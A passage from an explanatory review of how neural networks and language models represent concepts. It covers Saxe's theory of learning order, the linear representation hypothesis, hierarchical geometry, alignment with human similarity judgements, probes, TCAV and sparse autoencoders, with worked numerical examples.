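where τ sets the time scale. Growth is slow at first because each layer's weights change in proportion to the other layer's weights, and both start near zero. It then speeds up, and it does so sooner for modes with a larger s. Starting from a strength of ε, a mode gets to within ε of its final strength in a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). With ε = 0.01, "living thing" takes 2.1τ, animal against plant 3.0τ, and the single items 4.6τ. In a network with only one layer of weights, the times are 5.6τ, 5.2τ and 4.6τ, so everything arrives at roughly the same time.

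The network's predictions for the salmon show what this order means in practice:

| Modes learned so far | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Swims | Flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living thing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also animal against plant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Also canary against salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle stage, the network gets worse at predicting whether a salmon can fly, although it has never received an example of a flying fish. It has separated animals from plants but still represents the two animals identically, and one of them can fly. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to children's belief that worms have bones, which nobody could have taught them by example, and prove that a network with one layer never makes such temporary errors.

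The same process affects how widely the network extends new facts. Suppose it learns that canaries are warm-blooded by changing only the connections from its internal representation to this new property. If it has learned only the first mode, it gives every item a score of 1 for being warm-blooded. After the second mode, the salmon still gets 1 but the oak gets only 0.21. By the end of training, the salmon gets 0.37 and the oak 0.14. Children also extend new facts less widely as they get older.

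Not every grouping in the data is strong enough to learn. For categories that don't overlap, Saxe and colleagues derive a threshold. Suppose a category has K_o items and K_f typical properties, in a world of N_o items and N_f properties. Its members have each typical property with probability p, and everything else in the data occurs with probability q. The network learns the category only if

(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f) > 1

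With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, a category with 40 items and 40 properties scores 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category with 30 of each scores 0.71, so the network can't distinguish it from noise.

### What the linear theory leaves out

Real networks need nonlinear steps to recognise birds or write text. In an earlier simulation, a nonlinear network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers. So the order of learning seems to carry over to nonlinear networks, but Saxe and colleagues are clear that much else does not. Their network can't make the meaning of one input depend on another, work out what causes what, or keep track of who did what to whom.

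People also chose the properties. If the data had also included three properties shared by canary and rose, such as colours, and three others shared by salmon and oak, the division between those two pairs would have an eigenvalue of 7. The network would learn that division before the one between animals and plants, whose eigenvalue would stay at 3. The theory explains how a network learns the strongest structure in its data, which need not be the structure a biologist would choose.

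The mathematics is similar for a language model, although nobody selects its properties in this way. Nava and Wyart assume that words closer together in the WordNet hierarchy occur together more often. They confirm this on average, and find that M falls off roughly exponentially with distance. The table of M values for "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" therefore has the same form as the item-overlap matrix, with the highest values on the diagonal, lower ones within each pair and the lowest between animals and plants. Any table of that form has the same eigenvectors in the same order. In Saxe's theory, a network learns the broad distinctions earlier, while in Nava and Wyart's, those distinctions take up more of the final geometry.

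### Concepts as directions in a language model

The idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that researchers use it for three different claims:

- The vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman", and the same holds for other pairs that differ only in gender.
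- A linear probe can measure the concept, for example by reading from the model's activations how likely the next word is to be French.
- Adding a vector to the activations can change the concept, for example from English to French, without changing other concepts.

They relate the three through the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x). It also stores a vector γ(y), called an unembedding, for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, as in the striped-chest example.

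The exact version of the hypothesis is about pairs of words that differ in only one concept. The unembeddings represent the concept of male against female linearly if there is a single vector g such that, for every such pair,

γ(queen) − γ(king) = αg, with α > 0

The direction g must be the same for every pair, though the size of α may vary. The claim about measurement follows because the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then α(λ(x) · g), which is linear in the model's representation. For the claim about intervention, Park and colleagues define a matching direction among the context vectors λ(x) and prove that adding it makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is English or French.

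Whether two concepts are at right angles depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose two unembeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A linear transformation can turn them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are at 45 degrees, and a compensating transformation of λ(x) keeps every prediction the same. Training depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't determine the angles. Park and colleagues therefore choose a measure of angle under which independent concepts are at right angles. In practice, they whiten the unembeddings, which means rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions.

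Their experiments on the LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters support the hypothesis for various concepts. But the definition only covers concepts that a pair of single words can express. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, notes that it is unclear how to apply the definition to "truthfulness".

### Hierarchies as right angles

"Animal" has no natural opposite, so it needs a different definition. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give such a concept its own vector. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "eagle". This requires every animal word to have the same dot product with the vector. Words for other things should have a dot product of zero.

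The vector for "animal" is therefore at right angles to the difference between "bird" and "animal". In a toy space with three dimensions, "animal" might be (2, 0, 0), "bird" (2, 1, 0) and "mammal" (2, 0, 1). Each narrower concept is the broader one plus a vector at right angles to it. "Bird" and "mammal" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share the "animal" part. A category with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms a shape with one corner for each value.

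Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, using 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet. They estimated each vector from 70% of a concept's words and checked it on the rest. Members of a concept should score 1 and other words 0. For the noun concepts, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0.

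They also calculated the effect of adding the direction from plant to animal. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average. But the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds between particular pairs of words often shifted considerably.

These results concern only the last step of the model. Adding a vector there changes the log-odds by an amount that depends only on the unembeddings, not on the text, so the experiment can't show that earlier layers use the same hierarchy. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, study the earlier layers and include multi-word names, such as "Babe Ruth", which falls under "baseball player". According to Nava and Wyart's summary, a linear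 transformation can predict a broader concept's representation from that of a narrower one.

### Does the geometry come from meaning?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles and shapes appear almost everywhere. It applies the same procedure to made-up categories, one of which contains "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and gets similar pictures. Random, untrained unembeddings also produce similar pictures.

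The proposed explanation is that Gemma's vectors have 2,048 entries. The cosine between two random vectors with that many entries averages 0, with a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. Whitening strengthens the effect. In a model with at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy would then pass the test.

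The critics also make a weaker objection, that words for joy score around zero on the vector for sadness when opposites should score below zero. But Park and colleagues' vector distinguishes sad words from all others, so by their definition a joyful word should score zero, just as an unrelated word like "toaster" should.

The 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper includes controls that answer part of the main objection. When they estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, real parent and child concepts stayed close to right angles. With shuffled unembeddings, the cosine was around −0.2, which is far from zero in a space with so many dimensions. The scores of held-out words are even better evidence, because a vector estimated from some bird words could not pick out other bird words if the category were arbitrary. A picture of a category as a neat shape provides little evidence.

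Nava and Wyart accept that the hierarchy is real but question what it shows about the model. They built vectors using only the average rate at which words co-occur at each distance in WordNet, and these vectors also placed parent and child concepts close to right angles. In word2vec and in Gemma's unembeddings, the main directions matched the predicted order from broad to fine much better than when the researchers shuffled the words. So the geometry may be a by-product of word statistics rather than something the model developed to reason about categories. However, their derivation applies to word2vec, and nobody has yet extended it to large language model training. It also leaves out words with several meanings.

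### When one direction isn't enough

Some concepts don't fit on a line. December is next to January, but a line from January to December puts them at opposite ends. A circle keeps them adjacent, but it needs two dimensions. Nava and Wyart cite work from 2025 and 2026 that found circular features in language models and concluded that the months form a circle because those in the same season occur in similar texts. Saxe and colleagues had already derived circular patterns for items related in a ring. These cases contradict the idea that every concept is a single direction, but they support the idea that the geometry follows from the statistics of the data.

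Word order is a more serious problem. If a model represented a sentence as the sum of its concept vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks combine each word's vector with a vector for its role, then add the results. In a toy version, "cats" and "subject" are both (1, 0), while "dogs" and "object" are both (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of the word by every entry of its role gives a small matrix for each pair. Leaving out the verb, the matrices for "cats chase dogs" add up to one with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while those for "dogs chase cats" add up to a different one, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

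McCoy and colleagues report that this scheme closely approximates representations in seven language models. They also edited a model's representation of a sentence about a clever doctor who helped a lawyer, moving "clever" from the subject to the object. The model then behaved as if the sentence had described a clever lawyer. Because they intervened inside the model, this is better evidence that the model uses the structure than a resemblance between shapes would be.

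### Does the structure refer to anything?

Everything so far has been about how representations relate to each other. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to a system that only relates them to other symbols. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and compared the system to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words.

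The table of living things illustrates the objection. If someone swapped the labels "canary" with "oak" and "salmon" with "rose", and "moves" with "has roots", "flies" with "has bark" and "swims" with "has petals", the ones and zeros in the table would stay the same. A network trained on it would learn the same modes in the same order, and nothing in its numbers would determine whether the first item is a bird or a tree.

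Harnad's answer was to ground some symbols in perception and build the rest out of them. A bird classifier has perceptual contact with the world, because light reflected from real birds produced its photographs. But this contact doesn't guarantee the right concept, since a classifier with the same contact could still recognise ducks by the water behind them.

For models trained only on text, one reply is that the people who wrote the text were in contact with the world, so the world's patterns carry over into what they wrote. Nava and Wyart describe work showing that co-occurrence can arrange the vectors for cities like a map, because location affects which cities people mention together. Real language is also much less symmetrical than the toy table, which leaves far fewer ways to swap the labels unnoticed. Text therefore contains a great deal of information about the world, but Harnad could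 reply that a diagram shaped like France still needs something to make it a map of France.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a network's internal state can refer to something in the world if training selected the state for its connection to that thing. They think training on people's preferences can select such states when it rewards a model for getting facts right, and that learning to predict text may do so in some limited domains. If they are right, a model doesn't need a camera or a body for its states to refer to the world, and having them wouldn't be enough. Whether this counts as meaning depends on a theory of reference that other philosophers dispute.

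Researchers do not need to settle this dispute to test whether a direction labelled "bird" predicts a model's behaviour. But the swapped table shows that two structures can match perfectly while every label is wrong, so to attach the right labels, researchers need words or photographs whose meaning people already know.

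## Do networks organise the world as people do?

A network can group canaries with other birds and still group most other things differently from people. To measure how well its groupings match people's, researchers need a record of how people organise concepts. They may use an existing hierarchy or the vocabulary of a field such as chess, or ask people which objects are alike.

### Mistakes that stay within a category

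Boggust and colleagues' method, abstraction alignment, measures how far a network's confusions stay within a human category. It uses a concept hierarchy, such as one that places "oak" under "tree". For each photograph, the researcher enters the network's probability for every class at the bottom of the hierarchy. The researcher then adds up the probabilities level by level, so "tree" receives the total for oak, maple, pine and the other trees.

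The next step is to compare how spread out the probabilities are at the two levels, using the entropy

H = −Σ v log₂ v

where v is the probability of each concept. Entropy is 0 when one concept has all the probability. If it falls sharply from the lower level to the higher one, the network was mostly choosing between members of the same human category.

Three simplified examples, adapted from the paper, show the difference. In each, the network gives one class 60% and two others 20%.

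| Classes with 60%, 20% and 20% | One level up | Entropy before | Entropy after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, maple, pine | Tree 100% | 1.37 | 0 | 100% |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | Fish 60%, aquatic mammals 40% | 1.37 | 0.97 | 29% |
| Elephant, mushroom, bottle | Three unrelated categories | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0% |

Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a small image network and CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs with 100 classes in 20 groups. The network classified 67.7% of the test photographs correctly. It settled on one class or one group in nearly half of all cases, but these included only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of its mistakes, it spread its probability over at least four separate concepts. It did better on some groups than others. For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, moving up to "people" removed 74% of the uncertainty.

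A poor match can also result from a flaw in the hierarchy. CIFAR-100 puts exactly five classes in each group, so it splits vehicles arbitrarily into two groups. It also separates sharks from whales because of biological differences that are hard to see in a photograph 32 pixels wide. Someone who only needs the network to recognise visual similarity could reasonably change the hierarchy instead of the network.

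The same method can show that a language model's wrong answer is nearly right. When one model was asked for a composer's profession, its top answer was "photographer", but all its probability was on kinds of artist. More strangely, the models often split their probability between "lawyer" and "painter". The language researchers who examined the results suspected that this was an accident of the training text.

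The medical part of the study compared the official hierarchy of disease and procedure codes with the codes that staff, rather than a model, had assigned to 3,372 hospital records. Experts found too many codes for "other" and "unspecified" conditions, and worried that there were few for pregnancy and childbirth. A model could reproduce such records perfectly and still not follow the medical standard.

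Abstraction alignment infers a network's categories from the network's uncertainty, so it reveals little about cases where the network is confident and correct.

### The odd one out

Psychologists also study how people organise objects by showing them three at a time and asking which is least like the other two. This method doesn't require a hierarchy. The third object provides a context for comparing the others. As *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains, people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

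Researchers can put the same question to a model that answers in words. For other networks, they calculate an answer from the activations. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) takes the dot product of each pair of representations and treats the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example of choosing the odd one out from photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. Suppose a toy network has one number for fur and one for background colour, and represents the fox as (1, 2), the starfish as (0, 2) and the cat as (1, 0). The dot product is 4 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and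 cat, and 0 for starfish and cat, so the fox and starfish are the most similar pair and the cat is the odd one out.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared human choices with 4.7 million choices from each of two models that are now several generations old. ChatGPT-3.5 received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. They gave each of 1,854 objects a list of 66 numbers, fitted so that dot products between the lists predicted a model's choices. Most of the 66 dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related".

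Of these dimensions, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a dimension fitted to human choices. People had dimensions for red and black that both models lacked. ChatGPT received only general descriptions of the objects, which didn't give the colours in the photographs, but Gemini received the photographs themselves. The models also made some finer distinctions than people did. For example, ChatGPT had separate dimensions for wild animals and livestock.

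Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models to judge the similarity of pairs of natural objects. They found that the main axes of the models' judgements corresponded strongly to those of people's judgements.

### Agreement in behaviour and in structure

These studies use a model's answers to infer how it organises concepts. That may be enough to predict other answers of the same kind, but a researcher who wants to intervene on a concept needs to know how the network represents it internally.

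Du and colleagues compared the two kinds of agreement in Qwen2-VL, a model whose activations can be inspected. For 48 objects, the similarities inferred from its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with human similarities, while those calculated from its image activations had a correlation of 0.42. The two sets of model similarities had a correlation of 0.38 with each other. For the text model Llama 3.1, the correlations with human similarities were about equal, at 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for activations.

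The activations from Qwen2-VL came from the part of the model that processes images. The language layers that follow may organise objects more as people do, so the result doesn't show that the organisation behind the model's answers is unlike people's. The description "human-like" is incomplete unless researchers say which outputs or layers they examined.

The way researchers ask about similarity also affects how closely models appear to match people. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared several ways of eliciting similarities. A language model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 80% of the variance in similarities estimated from people's choices on the same task, but only 69% of the variance in people's ratings of pairs. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) instructs models to ignore the background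 of each image, which could help with a case like the fox and the starfish without changing the model's weights.

### Categories and their typical members

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the internal vectors of more than 40 language models capture such differences, using psychologists' data from the 1970s on 1,049 items in 34 categories.

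The k-means algorithm sorted each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance between these groups and the human categories, and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times as large.

The models were much worse at typicality. Shani and colleagues compared human ratings of typicality with the distances between word vectors, such as those for "robin" and "bird". The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models designed to generate text. These figures come from the input vectors, before the model processes the word in context, but the layers that separated categories best did even worse on typicality. A model could still represent typicality in some other way, for example as a separate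 direction.

Shani and colleagues also asked how people and models balance compression against detail. They scored each way of grouping items with

L = I(X; C) + β × D

I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. With eight items in two equal groups, knowing the group halves the possibilities, which is one bit. Fewer bits mean more compression. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, so it measures how much detail the grouping loses. Shani and colleagues set β to 1. The groups derived from models always scored lower (better) than the human categories. They conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that seem inefficient because these help them reason flexibly.

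The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion, because k-means chooses groups to make D small. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the bat at 2 and the dog at 7. People group the bat with the dog because both are mammals, which gives L = 1 + 3.25 = 4.25. K-means groups the bat with the birds, which gives L = 0.81 + 0.5 = 1.31. K-means gets a lower L because it uses the vectors to choose the groups, and it would have the same advantage with almost any vectors. The results on categories and typicality don't have this problem, so they are better evidence of how the models differ from people.

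### Training a network towards human judgements

If a network organises objects differently from people, researchers can try to change it. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) did this in three steps.

They took a trained vision model, left it unchanged, and used human odd-one-out choices to learn a linear transformation of its representations. In the toy network, such a transformation might triple the number for fur and halve the one for background colour. The fox becomes (3, 1), the starfish (0, 1) and the cat (3, 0). The fox and the cat now have a dot product of 9, while the fox and the starfish have a dot product of 1, so the starfish is the odd one out.

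The transformed model matched 61.7% of human choices in a test. People disagree with one another, so the researchers put the realistic maximum at about 67%. They then used this model as a teacher to judge far more photographs than people could have judged, and trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's similarities.

To test these models, they collected new judgements from 473 people at three levels of detail. Guessing would give 33%.

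| Type of comparison | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the boundary of a category | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The models could exceed the agreement among people because the test compared them with the majority's choice, from which individuals often differ.

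Before this training, the models were worst at the broadest distinctions. This may be consistent with Saxe and colleagues' theory that networks learn broad categories first, because the theory is about the strongest structure in the data, and in photographs that structure may be visual. One of the original models placed lizards near some plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background. Muttenthaler and colleagues also suggest that standard training mainly rewards models for telling close matches apart, which does little to teach them what a dog and a fish have in common.

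The human structure also helped the models with tasks other than imitating people. In 32 of 40 comparisons, they became better at recognising a new class from a single photograph. They also became more accurate, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on photographs that vision models tend to misclassify.

However, the method doesn't account for how context affects similarity, or for systematic differences between cultures and individuals. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that human judgements contain mistakes, which a technical system shouldn't always copy.

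### Human concepts in chess networks

Language models learn from what people have written, so it isn't surprising that they acquire human categories. AlphaZero is a more interesting case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained probes on its activations and found that the probes could detect many concepts that human players use. Many of these became easier to detect as training progressed.

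In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reported a less encouraging pattern in a different network. They examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They tested six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares from which the opponent's pawns can't easily drive a knight away). In early layers, the best of their three kinds of probe detected some concepts with up to about 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

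Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a shift from human concepts to alien ones. That is possible, but more ordinary explanations exist. Early layers are close to the description of the board, so a probe may compute a concept such as control of the centre from the positions of the pieces. Later layers prepare the move, so the network may drop information it has already used. The researchers didn't intervene on any of the concepts, so the study doesn't establish which ones the network uses to choose its moves.

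They also trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. They say accuracy fell by 10 to 20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but their detailed results show smaller falls, of 4 to 11 percentage points with the best probe. Some of the loss may also come from the probes rather than the network, because the probes were trained only on ordinary positions.

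### Will capable networks arrive at the same concepts?

If networks come to share human concepts as they improve, interpretability should become easier. Two hypotheses give reasons to expect some convergence.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that the same world produces both images and text, and that a network has fewer workable ways to represent that world when it must do many tasks well.

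According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, would discover the same concepts because those concepts are features of the world. Most details of a physical system make no difference to things far away from it, so a summary is enough to predict its effects there. For example, to predict how hard a balloon pushes against its surroundings, someone needs the pressure of the gas, but not the position of every molecule.

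The odd-one-out studies fit both hypotheses but are weak evidence for them. A language model could learn human categories from human writing even if nothing in nature favoured those categories. AlphaZero provides a better test because it had no human games to copy. But the probes used on it tested only for concepts people already had, so they couldn't reveal how much of its knowledge was different.

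Other findings count against a strong version of convergence. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that vision models with different training objectives had quite dissimilar representations. The models became much more alike only after they were trained on human-like judgements, so much of the structure they then shared came from people. Among language models, the small BERT matched human categories as well as far larger models did, which one would not expect if capability alone brought networks closer to people.

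A model's access to sensory data also seems to matter. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 words. The models recovered features of concepts that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not those that do. Supporters of convergence can reply that such models lack the relevant data and would catch up if they had it. The missing colour dimensions in Gemini suggest that access to images isn't always enough, though a newer model might do better.

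Muttenthaler and colleagues' teacher model is the strongest evidence for a weaker form of convergence. Its underlying network never changed, yet a linear transformation brought its agreement with human judgments close to the limit set by people's disagreement with each other. The information needed for human distinctions must already have been in the network's activations, but the network gave more weight to other information. If that is common, researchers have good reason to search networks for human concepts, but they shouldn't expect those concepts to be the ones that most affect the network's output.

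## How are human concepts found in a trained network?

Researchers can start with a human concept, such as "striped chest", and look for a direction in the network's activations that matches it. Or they can split the activations into parts and look for a name for each part. Unlike the first approach, the second can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, but someone then has to work out what they are.

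### Starting from a concept

Suppose a researcher collects 200 photographs of birds with striped chests and 200 of birds with plain ones, runs them through the bird network, and records the activations h at one layer. The researcher then trains a probe, usually a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the chest is striped. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b until p is close to 1 for the striped birds and close to 0 for the plain ones. The vector w then gives the concept's direction. In the earlier toy layer, the striped bird scored 0.92 along the direction (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and the plain bird scored −0.46. If w is five times that direction and b is −1.15, the probe gives the two birds probabilities of 97% and 3%. To find out whether the probe works, we need to test it on photographs that it was not trained on.

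According to Barez and colleagues, this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used probes to search language networks for grammatical categories, word roles and sentence length.

A probe can't show whether the network uses the concept. Kim and colleagues address this with TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), their method for measuring the influence of stripes on "zebra". The concept activation vector v is the probe's direction, scaled to length one in the examples here.

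Let s(h) be the network's score for "Savannah sparrow", given the activations h. The gradient ∇s(h) lists how fast this score rises as each activation increases. Its dot product with v is how fast the score rises along the concept direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which that number is positive:

TCAV = (photographs of Savannah sparrows with ∇s(h)·v > 0) / (all photographs of Savannah sparrows)

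For example, a photograph with the gradient (−0.5, 0.5, 0.2) counts because its dot product with (−0.6, 0.8, 0) is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. A photograph with the gradient (0.4, 0.1, 0.9) doesn't count because its dot product with the same vector is −0.24 + 0.08 = −0.16. If 40 of 50 photographs count, the TCAV score is 0.8.

A score of 0.8 means little without a comparison, because a meaningless direction can also score highly. This can happen because the gradients for one class often resemble each other. If the remaining layers were linear, every photograph would have the same gradient, and almost any direction would score exactly 0 or 1.

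Kim and colleagues therefore train the direction many times, each time contrasting the concept's examples with a different random set of images. They also train fake-concept directions, each separating one random set of images from another. Suppose the striped-chest directions score between 0.74 and 0.86, while the fake ones range from 0.1 to 0.9 and average 0.5. A statistical test can check whether the difference between the averages is larger than chance would produce. If the striped-chest scores varied as widely as the fake ones, the researcher should discard the result.

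This comparison can't correct a bad collection of examples. If most of the striped birds are standing in grass, the direction will partly represent grass in every run. The TCAV score also uses only the sign of each change, so a photograph whose species score barely rises counts as much as one whose score rises sharply.

### Present but not used

In the earlier example of water in the background, suppose a layer has one number, h₁, for the shape of the beak and another, h₂, that is 1 if there is water and 0 otherwise. If the score for "duck" is 3h₁, its gradient is (3, 0). The dot product of this gradient with the water direction (0, 1) is zero, even though a probe could detect water perfectly from this layer.

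A network can carry unused information because it starts with random weights, which pass on much of the input, and training does little to remove information that doesn't hurt performance. The property may also accompany something the network does use. If most ducks in the photographs are on water, a probe for water may be detecting ducks instead.

Some of a probe's accuracy may also come from what the probe itself learns during training, rather than from what the network represents. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. To test a probe for parts of speech, they give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network never learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. If this kind of probe gets 97% of the real parts of speech right and 92% of the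 random labels, we can learn little from its accuracy about how the network represents grammar.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers can intervene. One way is to erase the concept by subtracting the part of h that lies along v:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

For the striped bird with activations (0.2, 1.3, 0.7), this gives roughly (0.75, 0.56, 0.7), which scores zero along v. The researcher then runs the remaining layers on h′. If the network still recognises the species as well as before, it probably wasn't relying on that direction. Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical properties from the language model BERT in a similar way. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of how much erasing it worsened the model's predictions.

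Interventions can also mislead. The network may also encode the concept in a second direction, so erasing the first changes nothing. A large change can produce activations that no real photograph would cause, and the network's response to them may not reflect its normal behaviour. If the striped-chest direction also partly encodes grass, changing it affects both concepts. Researchers can reduce these risks by making small changes and comparing their effects with those of same-sized changes in random directions.

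### Starting from the activations

The opposite approach needs a way to divide activations into meaningful parts. Individual neurons are often unsuitable because they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, which works as long as few are active at once.

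A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It has two steps:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list z, in which the function σ sets most entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of h from z. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the matching entry of z is how much of that direction to add. Researchers call each entry, together with its direction, a feature.

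In the standard version, training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of z and multiplies the total by λ, which penalises the autoencoder for using many features. Suppose h is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild h exactly by adding 3 times the first and 4 times the second, or by using 5 times the third. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. Other versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps only the k largest entries of z.

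In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained autoencoders of a realistic size on the small language model Gemma-2-2B. The autoencoders expanded 2,304 activations into 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

The preference for few active features also causes a known fault called feature absorption. Suppose the network represents "bird" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) for a canary, so a canary is (1, 1). Using one feature for "bird" and another for what is special about canaries adds 2 to the sum of z. A single feature pointing towards (1, 1) adds only 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore learn a "canary" feature that already includes "bird", leaving the "bird" feature inactive for canaries. This could easily happen with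 the hierarchical geometry that Park and colleagues describe, in which each narrower concept is the broader one plus something extra.

### How a model writes and scores the labels

Nobody can examine 73,728 features by hand, so researchers have a language model label them. Korznikov and colleagues follow a common procedure. They take a random sample of 200 features and, for each one, collect up to 15 passages that activate it most strongly. GPT-4o-mini reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

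They then test the description on 100 further passages, 50 that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini uses the description to predict which passages activate the feature. The description's score is the share of correct predictions. If the model is right about 46 of the active passages and 44 of the inactive ones, the score is 0.90, while guessing would give 0.50. In a stricter version of the test, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates at each word, and its predictions are compared with the real values.

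A label that is too broad can easily pass the 100-passage test. Suppose a feature responds only to canaries, but its label is "birds". The label will be right about all 50 active passages. Random passages rarely mention birds, so it may be wrong about only one of the other 50, which gives a score of 0.99. The test would also rarely expose the absorbed "bird" feature, because few random passages would be about canaries. To catch such errors, a researcher has to choose inactive passages that fit the label.

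The score measures how well a label predicts when a feature is active, but not what the feature does. The rest of the model may not use it. Madsen and colleagues make the related point that a feature may help to rebuild an activation without being a causal unit in the model's computation.

### Labels from a knowledge structure

Free-form labels are hard to compare or reason with. Researchers can instead choose labels from an existing set of concepts and use its structure to build more precise labels.

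In 2017 David Bau and colleagues matched the units of image networks with concepts that people had marked in pictures. They scored each match by its intersection over union, which is the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. To illustrate with whole photographs instead of areas, if a unit is active for 100 photographs and 160 photographs show water, with 80 in both groups, the score for "water" is 80/(100 + 160 − 80) = 0.44.

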